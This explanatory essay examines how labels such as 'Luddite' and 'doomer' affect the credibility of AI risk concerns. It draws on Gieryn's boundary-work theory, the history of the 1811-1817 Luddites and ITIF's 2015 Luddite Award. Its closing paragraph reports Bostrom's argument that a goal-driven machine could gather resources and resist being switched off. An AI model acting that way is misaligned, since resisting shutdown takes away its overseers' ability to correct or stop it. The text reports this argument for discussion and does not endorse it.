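# How anti-progress labels shape which AI risk concerns are treated as credible

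## Anti-progress labels and the study of credibility

An anti-progress label is a name that presents a person or a concern as opposed to technological progress. The common ones in disputes about AI are Luddite, doomer, decel and anti-tech extremist. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Their name is now often an insult for people who dislike new devices, but Bowman (2026) points out in *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* that it was not always one. Doomer is a usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Decel, short for decelerationist, is a hostile name for someone who wants to slow AI development. People who are called these names often complain that the name takes the place of an answer, which is a causal claim that needs evidence.

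Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said on a podcast on 30 July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Amodei had been warning that the risks of AI were getting closer while the ability to handle them lagged behind. He said he also had a personal reason to want the technology soon. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next three or four years. Lichtenberg attributes to certain "doomers" the argument that nobody can build AI safely. In the same interview, Amodei dismissed that argument as "nonsense" and called the position "intellectually and morally unserious".

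Three questions about the label are easy to confuse: whether it describes Amodei accurately, whether it bears on the truth of his warning, and whether it changes who listens to him.

The label combined an expectation of disaster with a wish to slow AI development. In July 2025 the second part fit Amodei poorly. He called himself one of the most bullish people about how fast AI would improve, and he wanted government regulation, including a national transparency standard for developers. The label fit him better by September 2026, when he was urging firms to slow the development of increasingly powerful systems, according to AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026).

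The label applied to Amodei does not affect whether AI systems will escape human control. It can still give some indirect evidence to a listener who cannot check his argument and has to rely on his word, because someone who would predict disaster whatever the evidence is an unreliable source. But the label does not weaken his reasons, so a listener who can examine them does not need it.

Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that allies of President Trump were casting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". A memo by a Trump political adviser, then circulating in the White House, placed him among the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to get the most good out of philanthropy. The adviser blamed the movement for an "AI-doom pipeline". Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with the president, White House officials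 had advised against it because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The label by itself does not explain this resistance, because the advice came before the memo, people around the president also thought Anthropic too full of Democrats, and Amodei had fallen out badly with the administration that year. Nor does it explain why AI safety had meanwhile become a concern of both parties.

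### Boundary-work

Sociologists of science have studied contests of this kind for decades, mostly under the term "boundary-work", which Thomas Gieryn of Indiana University introduced. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, began with the long and unsuccessful search by philosophers and sociologists for a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Auguste Comte proposed reasoning joined to observation. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Robert Merton pointed to the social norms of scientists, such as organised scepticism. By the early 1980s, other scholars had found these features in activities that nobody calls science, or had found them missing from scientists' daily work.

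Yet people routinely separate science from non-science. Gieryn gives three examples: school administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and leave alchemy out, the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists and no psychics, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Jobs and money depend on these decisions. So he stopped asking what science essentially is and studied how scientists describe it in public to the audiences and governments that control the resources. Boundary-work is his term for these public efforts to distinguish real science from everything else in order to win or keep authority and resources. Scientists do this by attributing selected traits to science and pointing out that a rival lacks them.

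His first case is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few posts and little equipment. The churches were one of two groups that hindered Tyndall. They held authority over nature as well as the soul, and they used their influence over education to keep science out of the curriculum. When cattle plague struck in 1865 and cholera in 1866, the government asked for national prayers. In the "prayer gauge" debate that began in 1872, Tyndall encouraged an experiment to compare one hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for its patients. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious row. Tyndall distinguished science from religion by describing science as useful, empirical, sceptical of authority and free of emotion.

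Engineers and craftsmen were a different obstacle. Many Britons thought they had built the steam engines and telegraphs without any help from science, and if that was right, there was little reason to pay for research. Tyndall now described science as theoretical, because it looked for the causes behind the facts. The brewer knew from long experience the conditions under which beer succeeds but not the reasons, so he could not explain why a batch went sour. Tyndall also called science disinterested, whereas the mechanic wanted to make money, and argued that it deserved support as high culture, much as Homer does. This last argument gave him a reason for public grants that did not depend on profit, which he needed because Prime Minister Gladstone often held that industrialists would fund any profitable research.

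Tyndall thus described science as empirical and practical when he faced the clergy, but as theoretical and pure when he faced the engineers. In his conclusion, Gieryn classes this sort of boundary-work as expansion, because it claims authority over a subject that others now hold. He adds that it "seems" to have worked, since by 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of all civil expenditure. He is right to hedge, because Tyndall had died in 1893 and the rise in spending over the next two decades could have had many causes besides his lectures. In one direct contest, over how to light Britain's lighthouses, the engineers' advice prevailed and Tyndall resigned as adviser in protest.

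In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, phrenologists and their opponents, the university's anatomists and their allies, both claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty had its own organ in the brain, and that a trained person could read someone's character from the bumps on the skull. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, was popularly regarded as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. His opponents tried to destroy that reputation, arguing that he put a quasi-religious mission ahead of the search for knowledge and that his theory was too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments on Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton also challenged him to name a single practising anatomist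 who would stake a reputation on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts had already declared their contempt and could not be fair judges, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

Combe lost, and he did not get the university's chair of logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed debate on their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused to have a phrenological section. Physiologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a colleague. In 1983, Gieryn called the aim of such boundary-work "monopolization", meaning that scientists keep authority and resources for themselves by treating a rival within the field as an outsider, with words such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". Later writers often call the move itself "expulsion",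 and it is the type of boundary-work that anti-progress labels most resemble. But Hamilton used experiments as well as a label against phrenology. A rival can lose standing because of the evidence, the label or both, and the outcome alone does not show which.

Gieryn's last case, a year old when he wrote, began with Reagan administration officials' fear that the Soviet Union was building weapons with the help of openly published American research. In August 1982, the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due to be presented at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded that September with a report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel distinguished basic university research from the technology that others develop from it. It wrote that leaks came mostly from equipment sales, espionage and illegal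 trade, and very little from open scientific communication, so it wanted no restrictions on basic university research. Elsewhere in the report, the panel told legislators that America's technological lead rests on this research and that federal funding for it had stayed flat for about fifteen years.

The panel distinguished sharply between basic and applied science when it wanted freedom from control, but blurred the distinction when it wanted money. Gieryn calls this the protection of autonomy. It keeps outsiders, such as regulators, from directing insiders' work, partly by blaming others for bad consequences. He did not know whether it would succeed, and the administration had meanwhile begun a new review of how to control publication.

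All three types appear in the disputes around Amodei. When he forecasts mass unemployment as the head of an AI company, he is engaged in expansion, because he claims authority in labour economists' field. The label "doomer" contributes to expulsion, as does "unserious", Amodei's own word for people more pessimistic than he is. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was Amodei's main opponent in 2025, and Nvidia's response to Amodei's call for regulation is an example of protection of autonomy: "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation".

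Boundary-work can be honest. Gieryn declined to accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the Academy's panel of bad faith, because science really is both pure and applied, and both empirical and theoretical. Scientists can therefore choose among several true descriptions of science, and their interests guide which one they give a particular audience. Amodei's optimism about medicine and his alarm about control could likewise both be sincere, so one quotation is seldom enough to determine whether a label fits him.

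### Where the theory stops

Gieryn based his account on scientists defending their profession. He expected it to fit artists, craftsmen and physicians too, who also guard their own occupations, but many people who use anti-progress labels belong to no such group. Struyk's *Trump AI czar hits back at 'doomer cult' and mass-unemployment fears* reports that David Sacks attacked a "doomer cult" as the White House's AI czar. According to Northeastern University, the technology investor David Friedberg uses the Luddite label as an attack, while a group of young New Yorkers has proudly adopted it as the Luddite Club. An anatomist who said that Combe was no scientist was claiming to be one himself, but an investor or an official need not claim any expertise. He may appeal to patriotism or profit instead, and an official can refuse a meeting or cancel a rule without persuading anybody that the other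 side lacks knowledge.

The gap is narrower in Gieryn's later work. *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (Gieryn, 1998) follows scientific claims out of the laboratory into courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms, where people use rough cultural "maps" of science, faith, ideology and nonsense to decide whom to believe. An investor with a large audience can help draw such a map. Even so, the concept is most useful when someone's standing as an expert is at stake, and less useful when the contest is only about power.

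Nor can anyone use the theory to find out who is right. Gieryn left it to the public and its legislators to judge the Academy's recommendations. Phrenology was false, and the anatomists were right to reject it, even if they also stood to gain from doing so. Combe compared himself with Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose correct ideas experts had at first rejected, but the comparison was not evidence for phrenology. Similarly, when critics call a researcher a Luddite, the insult is not evidence that the researcher is right.

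### The three camps

Most disputes over AI are between three loose groups. Researchers and advocates in the AI safety camp are concerned mainly with loss of control, misuse and catastrophe from highly capable AI. Those in the AI ethics camp are concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour conditions and concentrated power. The pro-innovation camp consists of investors, think tanks, officials and researchers who hold that slowing AI does more harm than it prevents. Their case is serious, because people die when a cure arrives a few years late, as Amodei's father did.

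Amodei belongs to the safety camp and tells that story himself, so the camps overlap. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared safety and ethics papers and found that both raise concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, though their themes also differ in real ways. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) likewise said the two communities have aligned goals but different methods. The two still compete for attention and funding, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use Gieryn's term, boundary-work, for one part of that competition, the policing of who counts as doing "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

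A recurring argument in that contest is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are themselves critics of existential-risk claims, set it out in a review of 81 academic papers. They also make a point that any camp could use, which is that how plausible a future looks helps to decide whether politicians regard it as a legitimate use of their time. If that is so, a label that makes a risk sound like science fiction could keep politicians from considering it even if nobody has refuted it. The label might also fail to catch on, or it might discredit the person raising the risk without changing how the risk itself is seen.

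### Questions to put to a case

Agenda-setting is the process by which media and decision-makers come to discuss some issues and not others, while policy uptake is the adoption of a concern in a law, rule, official body or budget. Bareis and colleagues recount that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The speech put the concern on the agenda but had no legal force. California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms from AI, came closer to policy uptake. It drew a great deal of attention and passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it.

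With these terms in hand, one can put five questions to any episode of labelling:

1. Who labelled whom? A rival scientist, an investor and a president have different means of making a name count.
2. Which concern did the label serve to exclude? The target may be one claim, such as a forecast of unemployment, or everything a person says.
3. Was the label accurate at the time, given what the person had said and asked for?
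4. What then happened to attention, money and law? The three can move in different directions.
5. What else could explain it?

The last of these constrains the answer most, because labels usually appear alongside lobbying, elections, personal quarrels and ordinary disagreement about evidence, any of which can defeat a proposal. Status matters too. An observer of Silicon Valley whose views Qureshi summarises calls "doomer" the lowest-status label there, but people may shun the label because they already reject the view. Sometimes the cause is the technology itself. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were reconsidering because of what a new frontier model could do.

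## The Luddites of 1811 to 1817 and how their name became an insult

Luddite is the oldest anti-progress label still in use, and it began as a name that machine-breaking textile workers in the English Midlands and North gave themselves. They sent letters in the name of Ned Ludd, whom they also called General or King Ludd. According to legend, Ludd was a weaver from near Leicester who smashed two knitting frames in a rage in 1779. The *Nottingham Review* printed the story in December 1811, but nobody has found independent evidence for it. Someone who calls a critic a Luddite today is comparing the critic to these workers, usually on the assumption that the workers hated machines because they did not understand them. That assumption is wrong about most of the workers, though it is closer to the truth in some places than in others.

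### Stockings, woollen cloth and cotton

The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames. They did not object to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old and gave them their living. Most rented their frames from the hosiers, the merchants who employed them. Kevin Binfield describes two complaints in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), his edition of their letters and proclamations. Some hosiers used extra-wide frames to make large amounts of cheap material, which workers cut up and sewed into stockings, whereas a proper stocking came off the frame in one seamless piece. Hosiers also employed "colts", people who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. According to Binfield, the knitters objected because these practices lowered their wages and gave their trade a bad name.

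The knitters began in February 1811 by going into workshops and taking the jack wires out of the wide frames, which made the frames useless without destroying them. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, attackers smashed wide frames in the nearby village of Arnold and used Ludd's name for the first time. Attacks continued almost every night for several weeks, and the authorities caught nobody. The summer was quiet, but the attacks resumed in November after a bad harvest. In December, the *Leeds Mercury* reported that frame-breakers had destroyed four of the six frames in one house. They left the other two alone because the owners had not cut wages.

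In December 1811 the knitters also bargained publicly with the hosiers, partly through the two Nottingham newspapers, but failed to get their old rates back. Other texts from the same weeks were meant to intimidate. "Ned Lud's Proclamation" of 23 December, transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatened death to anyone who gave the town clerk information about frame-breaking.

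In the West Riding of Yorkshire, most Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface, or nap, with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened this work. The gig mill raised the nap, and a law from the reign of Edward VI in the sixteenth century had banned it. The shearing frame trimmed the nap, so a less skilled worker could do a cropper's job, though not as well. The croppers objected to the machines themselves. In a sworn statement in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a witness described men breaking ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine at his master's workshop. Their apparent leader warned that they would blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery set up.

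Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire faced steam-powered looms. The looms were in large factories, so attacking them took a crowd, which often came from a food riot. On 24 April 1812, between 60 and 100 people attacked a mill at Westhoughton that held 180 power looms, according to Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots*. Soldiers had been at the mill for much of that week but had left, leaving only 12 workers with borrowed guns to defend it. The superintendent rode to Bolton for help, but the attackers had destroyed the mill by the time he returned.

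Binfield thinks the war with Napoleon caused more of the distress than machinery did, because the government's Orders in Council cut off foreign customers by barring trade with France and its allies, while famine prices for food took up more of every wage. He points out that Luddism faded when the government rescinded the Orders and food became somewhat cheaper, although the machines were still there. This is reasonable evidence that machines alone did not cause the unrest, but weaker evidence about which cause mattered most, because in the same period employers made some concessions and the government used soldiers and spies against the movement.

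### Violence and punishment

In April 1812, about 150 Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire. Cartwright and a few soldiers held it, and two of the attackers died, according to The Victorian Web. An attempt on Cartwright's life failed the following week. On 28 April, Luddites ambushed another mill owner, William Horsfall, who employed 400 people and had vowed to "ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood". They shot him in the groin, and he died 38 hours later. An army officer reported that the people who gathered round him reproached him for oppressing the poor and gave him no help, according to *1813* on the history blog Executed Today. Yorkshire Luddites also raided houses for guns, and some took money.

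The government deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to Portugal in 1808, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm points out in *The machine breakers* (1952).

Parliament had acted before the worst of this violence. On 14 February 1812, the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill to make breaking stocking or lace frames punishable by death instead of seven to fourteen years in a penal colony. In the Commons debate of 20 February, according to Hansard, an MP named Hutchinson said that he would be the last man to defend the outrages but doubted that the bill would stop them. A week later the poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords, saying, "These men were willing to dig, but the spade was in other hands". The bill passed by a large majority and became law on 20 March.

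The Act had less practical effect than its fame suggests. The text in The Statutes Project's *The Frame Breaking Act* covers machines for making stockings and lace, so it did not apply to the shearing frames of Yorkshire or the power looms of Lancashire. Judges relied on older laws that already allowed them to hang people for demolishing a mill or breaking the tools of the woollen trade. They seem never to have passed a death sentence under the 1812 Act. Parliament replaced the Act's death penalty with transportation to a penal colony at the end of 1813 and restored the death penalty in 1817, when the movement was nearly over.

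The last large attack took place at Loughborough in Leicestershire. Navickas recounts in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising* that the lace manufacturer John Heathcot had installed a new type of frame and cut wages by a third. On 28 June 1816, sixteen men led by James Towle broke into his factory and destroyed more than fifty frames. Heathcot moved his business to Devon, and the Loughborough knitters were worse off than before.

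Her account gives the dates of the hangings that followed. For the earlier hangings, the history blog Luddite Bicentenary reprints trial reports and newspapers from the time in *13th June 1812* (2012) for Lancaster, *15th June 1812* (2012) for Chester and *12th January 1813* (2013) for York.

| Date of hanging | Place of trial | Number hanged | Offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1812 | Lancaster | 8 | Four for burning the Westhoughton mill, three for breaking into a house and stealing food, one for rioting and highway robbery |
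| 15 June 1812 | Chester | 2 | One for theft and setting fire to a house, one for burglary |
| 8 January 1813 | York | 3 | The murder of William Horsfall |
| 16 January 1813 | York | 14 | Five for the attack on Rawfolds mill, nine for robbing houses of arms, money or goods |
| 20 November 1816 | Leicester | 1 | The Loughborough attack |
| 17 April 1817 | Leicester | 6 | The Loughborough attack |

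The table lists 34 hangings, 27 of them while the 1812 Act was in force. It does not support the figure of 60 to 70 sometimes given for that period. Sixteen of the 34 died for attacks on mills or factories, though the charge at Leicester in 1817 was shooting at a guard. Most of the others were food rioters, burglars and robbers. Contemporaries treated all of them as part of one disturbance, which made Luddism look larger and more uniform than it was. The York court also sent six men to a penal colony for seven years because they had administered secret oaths or had been present when others did.

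### What historians have made of it

Hobsbawm wrote his essay because historians were still describing Luddism as pointless frenzy. He argued that machine-breaking was often "collective bargaining by riot". Striking was difficult because trade unions were illegal, knitters worked in scattered villages, and a hungry man might take a striker's place. Breaking the striker's frame prevented anyone else from working on it. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that most firms controlled their workmen by renting frames to them, and that destroying the frames was perhaps the workmen's most effective way to coerce the firms.

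Hobsbawm supported the argument with cases in which hatred of machines is an unlikely motive. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against labour-saving engines in 1675, against people who wore printed calico in 1719, against cheap immigrant labour in 1736 and against pay cuts in the 1760s. Each time, they were trying to protect their livelihood. Printers put up little resistance to the power press after 1815, apparently because they kept their position.

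This account fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well and the Yorkshire croppers much less well. Hobsbawm knew this and treated real hostility to labour-saving machines as a separate category. He thought it was weaker and less common than people usually believe, and that some small manufacturers shared it because the new machines favoured their large rivals. He also thought that breaking machines sometimes worked. After farm labourers wrecked threshing machines across southern England in 1830, the machines did not return on anything like the old scale. But he could not tell how much of this was due to the labourers and how much to farmers who had never much wanted the machines.

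E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) presents the Luddites as more than bargainers. Thompson saw them as defenders of what he called a moral economy, a shared belief that custom and law limited what an employer could do to wages and work, whatever the market allowed. Parliament was abolishing those limits in these years, repealing the old laws on the woollen trade in 1809 and those on apprenticeship soon afterwards. A cropper who wanted the ban on gig mills back was therefore asking for a law that had been in force until recently.

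In a much-quoted sentence from his preface, Thompson hopes to rescue the Luddite cropper and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He concedes in the same passage that these workers' hostility to the new industry "may have been backward-looking" and their conspiracies foolhardy, but he argues that later events should not be the only test of whether people acted reasonably at the time.

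Binfield's edition makes it harder to defend any single account of Luddism, because the writings differed by region. Courtney Salvey summarises its findings in a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, *Binfield, Kevin (ed), Writings of the Luddites* (2017). Midlands writers borrowed legal language and appealed to the charter of the Company of Framework Knitters. The weavers around Manchester, who had no such body to support them, mixed petitions and economic analysis with the language of the French Revolution, and one of their letters is signed "Eliza Ludd". Yorkshire writers moved quickly from attacking machines to attacking the political system. Salvey raises the concern that an editor who decides which texts count as Luddite may find the movement he expected. She thinks Binfield deals with this openly, but the problem remains because anyone could sign a letter "Ludd".

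None of these historians shows that the machines were a mistake. The economic case for them was already familiar in January 1813, when the judge Alexander Thomson made it to the grand jury at the opening of the York trials. In his speech, reprinted in Yorkshire On This Day's *Now! Then! 2024!* (2024), Thomson argued that cheaper production lowers prices, which raises demand at home and abroad and keeps people in work. If Britain gave up its machines, he said, other countries would use them, undersell British cloth and destroy the trade.

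In the long run, Thomson was largely right. Mechanised industry grew enormously, and British workers eventually became far richer than any cropper had been, but this took a long time. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only about 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On these figures, a cropper who was 25 in 1812 was 53 before wages in general began to catch up. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) likewise found that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Other economic historians, including Gregory Clark, date the rise in wages earlier.

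Machines explain only part of this delay. Britain was at war for much of the period, harvests failed, and the population roughly doubled. Population growth on that scale had usually pushed wages down in earlier centuries, so a defender of mechanisation can argue that without machines wages would have fallen instead of rising slowly.

Averages also don't show what happened to the trades that machines replaced. Yorkshire croppers told Parliament in 1817 that of 3,378 men in their trade, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. They had an interest in making the figures look bad, and trade was depressed after the war. Still, cropping by hand disappeared, and a general rise in wages after 1840 came too late for a man who had lost his trade in 1815. The economists' evidence covers the whole country over a century, so it is compatible with the croppers' complaint about a few thousand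 men over a few years.

### From a signature to an insult

The hostile portrayal of Luddites dates from the same trials. Thomson told the grand jury that "evil designing persons" had probably suggested to the workers that machines would take their jobs. When he passed sentence on 12 January, he told the condemned men they had acted under "a strange delusion". In June 1812, the *Lancaster Gazette* had similarly described the eight people hanged in Lancaster as "deluded wretches" who had listened to seditious neighbours. Luddite Bicentenary calls such reports of remorse on the scaffold scarcely credible, because newspapers printed them as a warning to others.

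Calling workers deluded implies that their grievances need no answer. Thomson did give an answer, and his economics was serious, just as Hamilton had given experiments along with his insults to the phrenologists. But Thomson left out the possibility that the machines could be good for the country and bad for croppers. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, accepted that possibility in 1821. In the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy*, he wrote that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed their interests was not a prejudice or an error.

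Later in the century, writers who celebrated the manufacturers exaggerated the riots. Hobsbawm suggests that the men of Manchester liked to think of themselves as heroes as well as good businessmen, and so needed dangerous enemies. By the middle of the twentieth century, the name was no longer tied to the textile trades. In 1956, a Labour spokesman assured Parliament that organised workers were "by no means wedded to a 'Luddite Philosophy'". He would not have needed to say this unless the name was already an accusation. Economists came to use "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must cause lasting unemployment across the whole economy.

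In *The Two Cultures*, a lecture he gave at Cambridge in 1959, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites". He meant that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. He objected on moral grounds, because he believed that industrialisation was the only hope of the poor and thought that comfortable people who looked down on it were forgetting what life had been like before. That is a good argument against nostalgia, but it has little to do with the framework knitters, who were poor themselves and worked machines every day.

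The novelist Thomas Pynchon replied twenty-five years later in an essay for the *New York Times*, *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?* (1984). He pointed out that the stocking frame dated from 1589, so it was not new when Ludd supposedly attacked it. He argued that people resented it because it concentrated capital and put people out of work. He ended by predicting that the next great challenge would come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

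A small group of American writers adopted the name. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* in 1990, and a "Second Luddite Congress" met in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996. The political theorist Langdon Winner defended these neo-Luddites in *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), denying that they opposed technology as such. He said they preferred simple tools, organic farming, renewable energy and local economies, and wanted social justice and ecology to guide technical change. That is true of some of them, but Glendinning's manifesto called for dismantling nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies and genetic engineering, so "anti-technology" is a fair description of it. Kirkpatrick Sale, another leading neo-Luddite, wrote a history of the original movement, *Rebels Against the Future*, which Binfield recommends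 only with caution because it turns Luddism into a general resistance to technology. Admirers as well as critics have therefore helped give the word its present meaning.

Winner's larger claim was that calling critics Luddites lets people keep them out of policy debates. His example was a panel on putting computers in schools, assembled by President Clinton's National Information Infrastructure Advisory Council. The panel's members came from electronics, communications, entertainment and education, and Winner says that virtually all of them were known supporters of the idea. Two prominent sceptics, Neil Postman of New York University and Larry Cuban of Stanford, were not invited. The panel's reports then stressed how unanimous its members were.

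If Winner's account is right, the council left out people with relevant knowledge, and its unanimity was weak evidence. But he does not show that they were left out because of the label. He quotes nobody who called Postman or Cuban a Luddite or kept them off the panel for that reason. The council's task was to promote a national computer network, so it had an obvious motive to choose enthusiasts, and it could have done so even if the word "Luddite" had never existed. The sceptics also kept their audience. Harvard University Press published Cuban's *Oversold and Underused*, a critical book on computers in classrooms, in 2001.

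Winner's opening observation may matter more. He noticed that people often begin even mild criticism of a technology with "I'm no Luddite, but". If that is common, the label affects what critics are willing to say long before anyone selects panel members. But he gives no figures, and speakers who use the phrase still go on to make their criticism.

By then the word had also become associated with terrorism. Ted Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, discussed him in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and said he was clearly a Luddite, but added that calling him one did not dismiss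 his argument.

### What the Luddites wanted and what the label implies

Words change their meaning, and most people who say "Luddite" are not making a claim about 1812, so Binfield is too strict in considering any use of the word outside its historical setting an error. But the insult gets some of its force from the idea that such people have already turned out to be wrong, so its accuracy depends partly on what the first Luddites wanted.

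| | The Luddites, 1811 to 1817 | What the label now implies | How fair this is to the Luddites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Wide frames, shearing frames and power looms | Technology in general | Unfair, though the croppers did want the shearing frame gone altogether |
| Knowledge | Skilled workers who knew their trades thoroughly, many of them machine operators | Ignorance of how technology works | Unfair |
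| Demands | Better wages, proper apprenticeship, sound goods, old laws enforced | A halt to progress | Partly fair, because the old laws would have kept some machines out |
| Forecast | Machines would cost them their wages and jobs | A groundless fear | Unfair about their own trades, fair if it means workers in general over a century |
| Methods | Petitions, negotiation, threats, machine-breaking, armed robbery and murder | Blind resistance, sometimes violence | Fair about the violence, unfair about the blindness |
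| Result | Some concessions, some delay, then defeat | Futility | Mostly fair |

The modern meaning of "Luddite" comes closest to fitting the croppers, who used violence to try to keep a machine out of their trade. If they had succeeded across the country, cloth would have stayed more expensive and other countries might well have taken the market. The term fits the framework knitters poorly, because they accepted the machine used in their trade and objected to how employers used it.

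A modern critic who wants a technology stopped has something in common with the croppers, while one who wants rules about pay, quality or training has more in common with the knitters. Sharing an opinion with either group does not make a critic violent. The scientists and entrepreneurs whose warnings about AI earned them a "Luddite Award" for 2015 had only spoken and written.

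## The 2015 Luddite Award for warnings about AI

The award came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation. Robert Atkinson founded it in 2006 and was its president for the next twenty years, according to ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*. The first Luddite Award, for 2014, went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas, which had banned Tesla from selling its electric cars directly to customers. HuffPost's *Anti-Tesla States Jabbed With Luddite 'Award'* reported that nearly 1,600 people voted online and that Atkinson hoped the result would push lawmakers to lift the bans.

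On 21 December 2015, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for the second award, two of which concerned AI. One was a group of "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. ITIF named the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking among them. The other was the campaign to ban "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. ITIF named Hawking again for this nomination, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky.

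The other eight were a mixed group:

- Vermont and other states, for limiting automatic licence-plate readers
- Europe, China and others, for favouring taxi drivers over the users of car-sharing services
- the US paper industry, for opposing electronic labels
- California's governor, for vetoing radio tags in driving licences
- Wyoming, for "outlawing citizen science"
- the Federal Communications Commission, for limiting broadband innovation
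- the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically modified food
- Ohio and other states, for banning red-light cameras

Some of these nominees were protecting an industry, while others had concerns about privacy or safety. ITIF called all of them neo-Luddites.

After a month of public voting, ITIF announced on 19 January 2016 that the AI alarmists had won with 27% of the vote. The announcement did not give the number of voters. Anyone could vote, so the result shows which nominee ITIF's online audience most wanted to mock, but it is weak evidence of public opinion on AI.

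### ITIF's case

In its summary of the nominations, ITIF (2015) credits innovation with higher incomes, better health and a cleaner environment, and argues that a society that rejects risk will stagnate. By this reasoning, people who persuade the public to fear new technology do damage even if they destroy no machines.

Price (2015), in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'*, quoted the entry on AI in ITIF's nominee report. ITIF wrote that fully autonomous machines, if they ever came, were "more like a century than a decade" away, and that this "should not be debatable". It argued that talk of doomsday in the meantime would weaken support for research funding among voters, officials and scientists. The January announcement added that panic could also discourage private investment.

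Five months later, Atkinson (2016) gave a fuller account in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths*, arguing that slower AI development would mean lower growth in income per person and slower progress in health care and the environment. He wanted governments to follow what he called the innovation principle, which is to assume that AI will be good on the whole and deal with risks if and when they arise. He rejected the precautionary principle, under which governments would regulate first to be safe.

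The European debate over genetically modified crops was a precedent for his worry. In 2016, advisers to the British prime minister, David Cameron, invited Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, to Downing Street. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls that they feared a repeat of that debate, which they thought had produced premature and overly strict rules. Russell, whom ITIF had criticised, grants that their concern had "some validity". If public fear can hold back a useful technology for decades, people who spread fear without good reason are responsible for some of the loss.

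The weak part of ITIF's case was its confidence about timing. In June 2015, ITIF held a debate on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with Russell on the panel. The speakers' estimates of when such machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015). Six months later, ITIF told readers that the question was closed. It also wrote that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligent machines to "seek to enslave or exterminate us". Bostrom actually argued that a machine could harm people without being hostile to them, because almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and people could be in the way.

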